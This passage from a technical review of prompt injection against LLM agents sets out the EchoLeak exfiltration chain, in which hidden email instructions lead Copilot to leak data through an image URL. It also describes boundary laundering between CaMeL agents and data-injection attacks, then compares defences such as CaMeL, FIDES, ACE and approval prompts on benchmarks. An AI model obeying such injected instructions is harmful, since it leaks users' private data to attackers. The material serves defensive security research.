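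1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions worded as though they were meant for the reader, which helps them past the injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and its search retrieves the email.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes private information from its context into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information out.

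The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak showed that the attack worked on a real product with its defenses in place, which laboratory benchmarks can't show. AutoJack also worked against real software and has no known victims.

### Comparing the two routes

| Case | How the attacker got in | Did a model have to obey? | Evidence of real attacks |
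|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Requests to an exposed server | No | Six flaws in CISA's catalogue |
| LiteLLM | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | No | Over 119,000 downloads |
| agent-framework | Unknown | No sign of it | At most 50 captured requests |
| durabletask and pantheon-agents | Stolen publishing tokens | No | Malicious releases on PyPI |
| Cline | Instruction in a GitHub issue, then a stolen token | Yes | About 4,000 downloads |
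| EchoLeak | Instruction in an email | Yes | None known |

Most of these cases involve conventional attack routes. Attackers have reason to prefer these, because an exposed server without a login gives the same result every time, whereas an injected instruction works only if it reaches a model, the model follows it and the model has access to a useful tool. The number of rows doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because one flaw in CISA's catalogue may represent thousands of break-ins and a malicious release may represent one upload.

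The comparison also depends on how much of each kind comes to light. Let C be the true number of conventional attacks and I the number that use injected text, and let c and i be the shares that anyone detects and reports. The public record then has the ratio

(C × c) / (I × i)

Suppose the record contains ten conventional attacks and one injection attack. If defenders report half of conventional attacks but only one in twenty injection attacks, there were actually 20 of each. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but there are good reasons to expect the reporting rate to be lower for injection attacks.

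Anyone can inspect a malicious public package, and eight security companies had published reports on the malicious agent-framework releases by the day after they appeared. An email that steers a shop's assistant, however, exists only in the shop's own systems. The assistant uses its normal tools with valid arguments, so the refund it issues looks like any other in the payment log. To recognise the attack, an employee would have to connect the refund with a sentence the model had read, perhaps months after someone planted it, and many applications don't keep the full context of each model call. A shop that does recognise the attack may still have no reason to tell anyone.

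Other biases make injection look more common relative to conventional attacks. Journalists and security companies like to report new kinds of attack on AI, so a confirmed injection is more likely to make the news than a stolen password. Conventional thefts also go unnoticed, and the LiteLLM malware might have run for longer if its creators had tested it properly. However, large and costly injection attacks are unlikely to be both common and undetected, since missing money and leaked customer records eventually prompt an investigation. Small ones, such as a refund for a product that works, could be frequent without appearing in the public record.

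## Tests of defences

Some defences, such as training, delimiters and detectors, try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. Others, such as fixed plans, permissions and sandboxes, limit what happens when the model obeys one. Many researchers compare defences on the AgentDojo benchmark because it measures completed tasks as well as successful attacks.

### Defenses that depend on a model

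The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after that text. Developers can also train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, or use a second model to detect or remove them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such methods generally depend on learned behaviour and so offer no hard guarantee.

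In 2025, the best reported defence of this kind on AgentDojo was a tool filter: the model first selects the tools the task needs, and the rest are removed. When Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The filter can't help if the attacker needs the same tool as the user. The kettle email requires the refund tool, which would then also be available for the coffee machine.

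By 2026, training alone protected some models better than this. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no protection beyond the models' own training. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The rate was also low for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 2.1%, but that model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attacks. AgentDojo dates from 2024, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness. Attackers who adapt to a defense do better than fixed test sets suggest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which such attackers got past most of twelve published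 defenses.

Detectors can also fail for simple reasons. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a furniture shop whose chatbot uses a classifier to reject questions on other subjects. The classifier makes one decision per message, so a customer can get a forbidden request past it by adding a question about sofas. A detector still makes an attacker's work harder, since the same text has to fool both the detector and the model it protects.

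### CaMeL on the kettle email

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

The planner needs a trusted request to work from. In the shop that can't be the customer's email, so suppose an employee has written a general instruction: answer each new email, and if the customer reports a damaged item and wants a refund, refund that order. A simplified plan might look like this:

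```
email  = read_email()
facts  = reader("Type of request? Order number?", email)
order  = get_order(facts.order_number)
ticket = search_tickets(facts.type)
if facts.type == "refund":
    issue_refund(order)
reply  = reader("Draft a reply", email, order, ticket)
send_email(email.sender, reply)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planner reads the employee's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the software fetches the email, so no customer's text can affect the steps.
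2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable without showing it to the planner.
3. The second model, called `reader` here, extracts the type of request and the order number. An instruction hidden in the email can make it return false facts, but it has no refund tool to call.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. The order number inherits the email's label.
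5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy. For a refund, the policy could require that the order belong to the sender of the email.

The attacker's sentence in the old teapot ticket now has little effect. The second model reads it while drafting the reply, but the program contains only one refund, for the order named in the email. The sentence could still make the model copy the earlier customer's address into the reply. The label would prevent that leak because it restricts the reply to people who may read the email, the order and the ticket, and the new customer may not read the ticket. The same check would also block a harmless reply that drew on the ticket, so the shop would have to leave old tickets out of its replies or remove the personal details first.

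### What CaMeL gains and costs

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its protection on in its developers' own evaluation. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models. When they gave every agent in their version of AgentDojo its own CaMeL planner, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They set no policies, so this improvement came from separating CaMeL's two models. Nearly all of the improvement was on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a company with a more resistant model would gain much less against these attacks.

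CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. For example, if a customer forgets to give an order number, an ordinary agent can look up the order by email address, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already covers that case. In other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the period requested and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued as normal.

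*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in that test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design that keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59. Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, also completed 59 but let through 20 more attacks than SecureClaw.

The model and the test setup probably account for much of the difference between 67% and 30% for the same design. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle results it has never seen, so it needs their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output to get reasonable performance.

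The main evidence against these designs comes from *INFUSE*, which tested CaMeL-style and Progent controls on five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither control clearly reduced the number of successful attacks, and nine of the ten confidence intervals overlapped those for the undefended agents. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable records. The only added defence that measurably improved security worked at the model level.

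INFUSE restricts this conclusion to its own adaptations, in which the agents worked through a command shell. A shell is probably a hard case for both designs, because a rule about which tools an agent may call achieves little when one tool can read, change and send almost anything.

### Agents that trust each other

A system of several CaMeL agents can fail even if each agent is secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one with an orchestrator, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address too.

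The first two planners never saw the planted text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a message for the notification agent, whose planner treated the message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and every successful attack on CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. They also prove that if users can make fairly ordinary requests and any tool returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that the whole system's plan is free of outside influence.

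The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving planner reads the instructions but can handle the data only by variable name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. All 949 attack attempts failed on each of the five models, which puts the true success rate for each model below about 0.4% on attacks like these. Multi-CaMeL scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL on AssetOpsBench. The guarantee covers systems in which one agent calls another as a tool, but doesn't yet extend to agents that read and write a shared state, as in a LangGraph program.

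### FIDES, ACE and a catalogue of patterns

Microsoft's FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, keeps more of the ordinary agent loop than CaMeL does. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time and can read trusted results. When a result would make the planner's context untrusted, the program stores the result in a variable. The planner can still read the contents, but a policy then blocks any later call that requires a trusted context.

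Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent and with a simpler design that always hides results in variables. All three used GPT-4o, and the completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Design | Successful attacks, policy off | Successful attacks, policy on | Tasks completed, policy off | Tasks completed, policy on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
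| Always hides results | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The policy alone stopped every attack but halved the work the ordinary agent could do. FIDES recovered about eight points of that loss. Its lead over the ordinary agent with the same policy grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

Some of the remaining loss comes from the tasks themselves. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the data contains, as when a user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, but only 5% of the office tasks are. A strict policy has to block payments like the one in this example because an attacker could have written the instructions in the file.

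CaMeL and FIDES both trust tool descriptions. *ACE* (2025) doesn't, because it plans before the system looks at any installed tool. For a request to summarize a document, the planner invents two abstract tools, one that loads a document and one that summarizes text, and writes a program that uses them. Another model then matches each abstract tool to an installed one. It judges every pair separately, so a vendor can't use its tool's description to get a competitor's tool excluded. Ordinary code checks where the data will go, and each tool runs in its own container.

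| Design | What the planner sees | When it fixes the steps |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The request and the tool descriptions | Before reading any data |
| FIDES | The request, the tool descriptions, trusted data and variable names | One call at a time |
| ACE | The request | Before seeing the tools |

None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark made ACE run the attacker's tool. The best pair of models matched the right tool in 82.1% of cases and ran it successfully in 91.7% of those, so it completed about 75% of tasks. ACE blocks the attacks by never giving a tool's output to its own models, so in the shop, a separate tool would have to read the kettle email and extract the order number.

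Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents with a limited purpose. All six are based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
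| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the tool calls before reading outside data | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text by variable name | Change the text inside the variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program uses |
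| Context minimization | The program removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence any step before the removal |

For a customer-service chatbot, the catalogue suggests an action selector that accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list, perhaps combined with context minimization. The selector would reject some legitimate questions that the developers hadn't foreseen. The catalogue's ten case studies compare designs by argument and report no attack success rates.

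*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check to CaMeL that examines the whole plan before it runs. The check uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about the sequence of events. A shop could use such a rule to reject any plan that issues a refund before looking up the order.

### What the guarantees leave open

A program with a fixed plan can still act on false data. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked, the second model will correctly extract a request for a refund, and the program will issue one. An attacker can also choose among branches that the planner has already written. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this as a limit of CaMeL's guarantee, which only prevents an attacker from adding new branches.

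*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the model, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL under ordinary policies. A stricter version of CaMeL that also tracked implicit influence stopped all of them. The other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

Even careful label tracking can miss some implicit influence. Consider this fragment of a plan:

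```
urgent = False
if email_mentions_deadline:
    urgent = True
```

If the email doesn't mention a deadline, the last line never runs and `urgent` keeps its trusted label, although its value now depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies such gaps in CaMeL. Leaking one bit this way would rarely matter, but CaMeL also retries failed programs, and an observer can learn a little more from each failure. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the labelling gap.

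Someone also has to write the labels and policies. ACE relies on users to label their data, and it can't detect a leak of data that they labeled wrongly. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels were certain to cover every attack. A real company wouldn't have that advantage. Their result of zero successful attacks is good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels correctly, but it doesn't show how well a company would decide which fields to distrust.

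The result of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as a success. By AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES succeeded with the policy on. Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and discounted them. The kinds of case they discounted included actions the policy allowed and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. A change to the text, such as a false hotel recommendation, might matter more to a company that sells travel advice.

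### Valid form and trustworthy content

Restricted generation, the technique behind Guidance, can help with one part of this problem by limiting what the model can output. If the city field in Semantic Kernel's hotel search can contain only names from a list of known cities, an injected instruction can't put code there. The protection depends on that list, because if the field can contain any string, the model can write a valid tool call whose city is a piece of Python. The code behind the tool must still handle the listed names safely, since the apostrophe in L'Aquila would break the original filter.

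| Field | Could it carry code? | Could it still be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | Yes, a false answer |
| A city from a list | No | Yes, another city |
| An eight-digit order number | No | Yes, somebody else's order |
| Any text | Yes | Yes |

An eight-digit number can take 10⁸ values, so it holds about 26.6 bits, which is far too little for a useful program but enough to identify any order in the shop. A correctly formatted number could still belong to another customer's order, so ordinary code has to compare the order with the sender's account.

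FIDES takes such limits into account through its labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a coding agent that must use unfamiliar software. A separate model reads the documentation and returns only a formal description, with limits such as 30 characters for a function name. The agent loses the documentation's explanations and examples, which programmers often find the most useful part.

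Costa and colleagues left restricted generation out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't measure how much it adds to security. The case for it rests mainly on the reasoning above, which is strong for short lists and yes-or-no answers but weak for any field that accepts sentences.

### Ordinary engineering in frameworks

Many measures need no special planner. The table shows where current software applies some of them by default and what evidence exists.

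| Measure | Default in current software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argument checks at the tool | Semantic Kernel checks search filters; its check on uploaded files is off | Query rewriting kept users' data apart in the 2023 LangChain experiments |
| Least privilege | LangChain leaves permissions to the developer | A read-only database account prevented changes to data in the same experiments |
| Sandbox | Semantic Kernel's Python plugin runs code in a cloud sandbox; MCP's way of starting local servers provides none | A download tool exposed by mistake gave agents a way out of Semantic Kernel's sandbox |
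| Human approval | GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code asks before any call that does more than read; LangChain offers approval as an option | Researchers have counted the interruptions |
| Pinned dependencies | LiteLLM's official Docker image fixes package versions | The image escaped the March 2026 attack |

Most of this evidence shows that a measure stopped particular attacks, but doesn't give a general success rate. The result also depends on how the developer applies the measure. A sandbox, for instance, contains harmful Python but doesn't stop an agent from revealing database records in a chart it was supposed to draw. To illustrate least privilege, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite the standard `find` command, which searches for files but can also run code on them. They recommend replacing it with a tool that only searches.

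Cui's analysis of agent repositories also found a possible guard, such as an allowlist, a login check or a path restriction, for 12.88% of the sensitive operations. The rest aren't necessarily open to attack, because some may never receive outside data and the analyzer can't detect protections that a company adds when it installs the software. It also can't determine whether the guards it found work. Still, the low figure suggests that developers can't assume the code they reuse checks what a model sends it.

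### Approval prompts and blocked work

When code can't decide whether an action is safe, the system usually asks a person to approve it. People who see many of these requests may stop reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. A shell command may mean nothing to the user, and an email can contain data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Messages are even harder to check through a voice assistant.

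One reply is to ask less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts the approvals an agent needs and defines its completion rate under a limit of k approvals per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent can finish without any help. The study introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

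| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The table can also be used to answer the complaint that strict designs block useful work. Earlier studies compared a secure agent that had to work alone with an undefended agent that could do anything. For a company that would require approval for consequential actions anyway, the fair comparison is with the first row, and compared with that row, the secure designs let an agent do more by itself. This argument is weaker for a company that would otherwise let its agent act freely.

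Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious item in the list authorizes it along with the others.

On WASP, a benchmark of agents that use simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and website. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. The tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

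All these approval counts are based on the assumption that a person would allow the right actions and stop the wrong ones. They measure how often an agent would interrupt its user, but not how carefully the user would read each prompt after seeing many others. Fewer prompts should help, and labels could show the reviewer where a request came from. The study leaves the design of these approval prompts to later work. It also notes that label checks can replace approval only as a protection against attacks. A model can still misread an honest customer's email and refund the wrong order, and a human reviewer may be the only one to notice.
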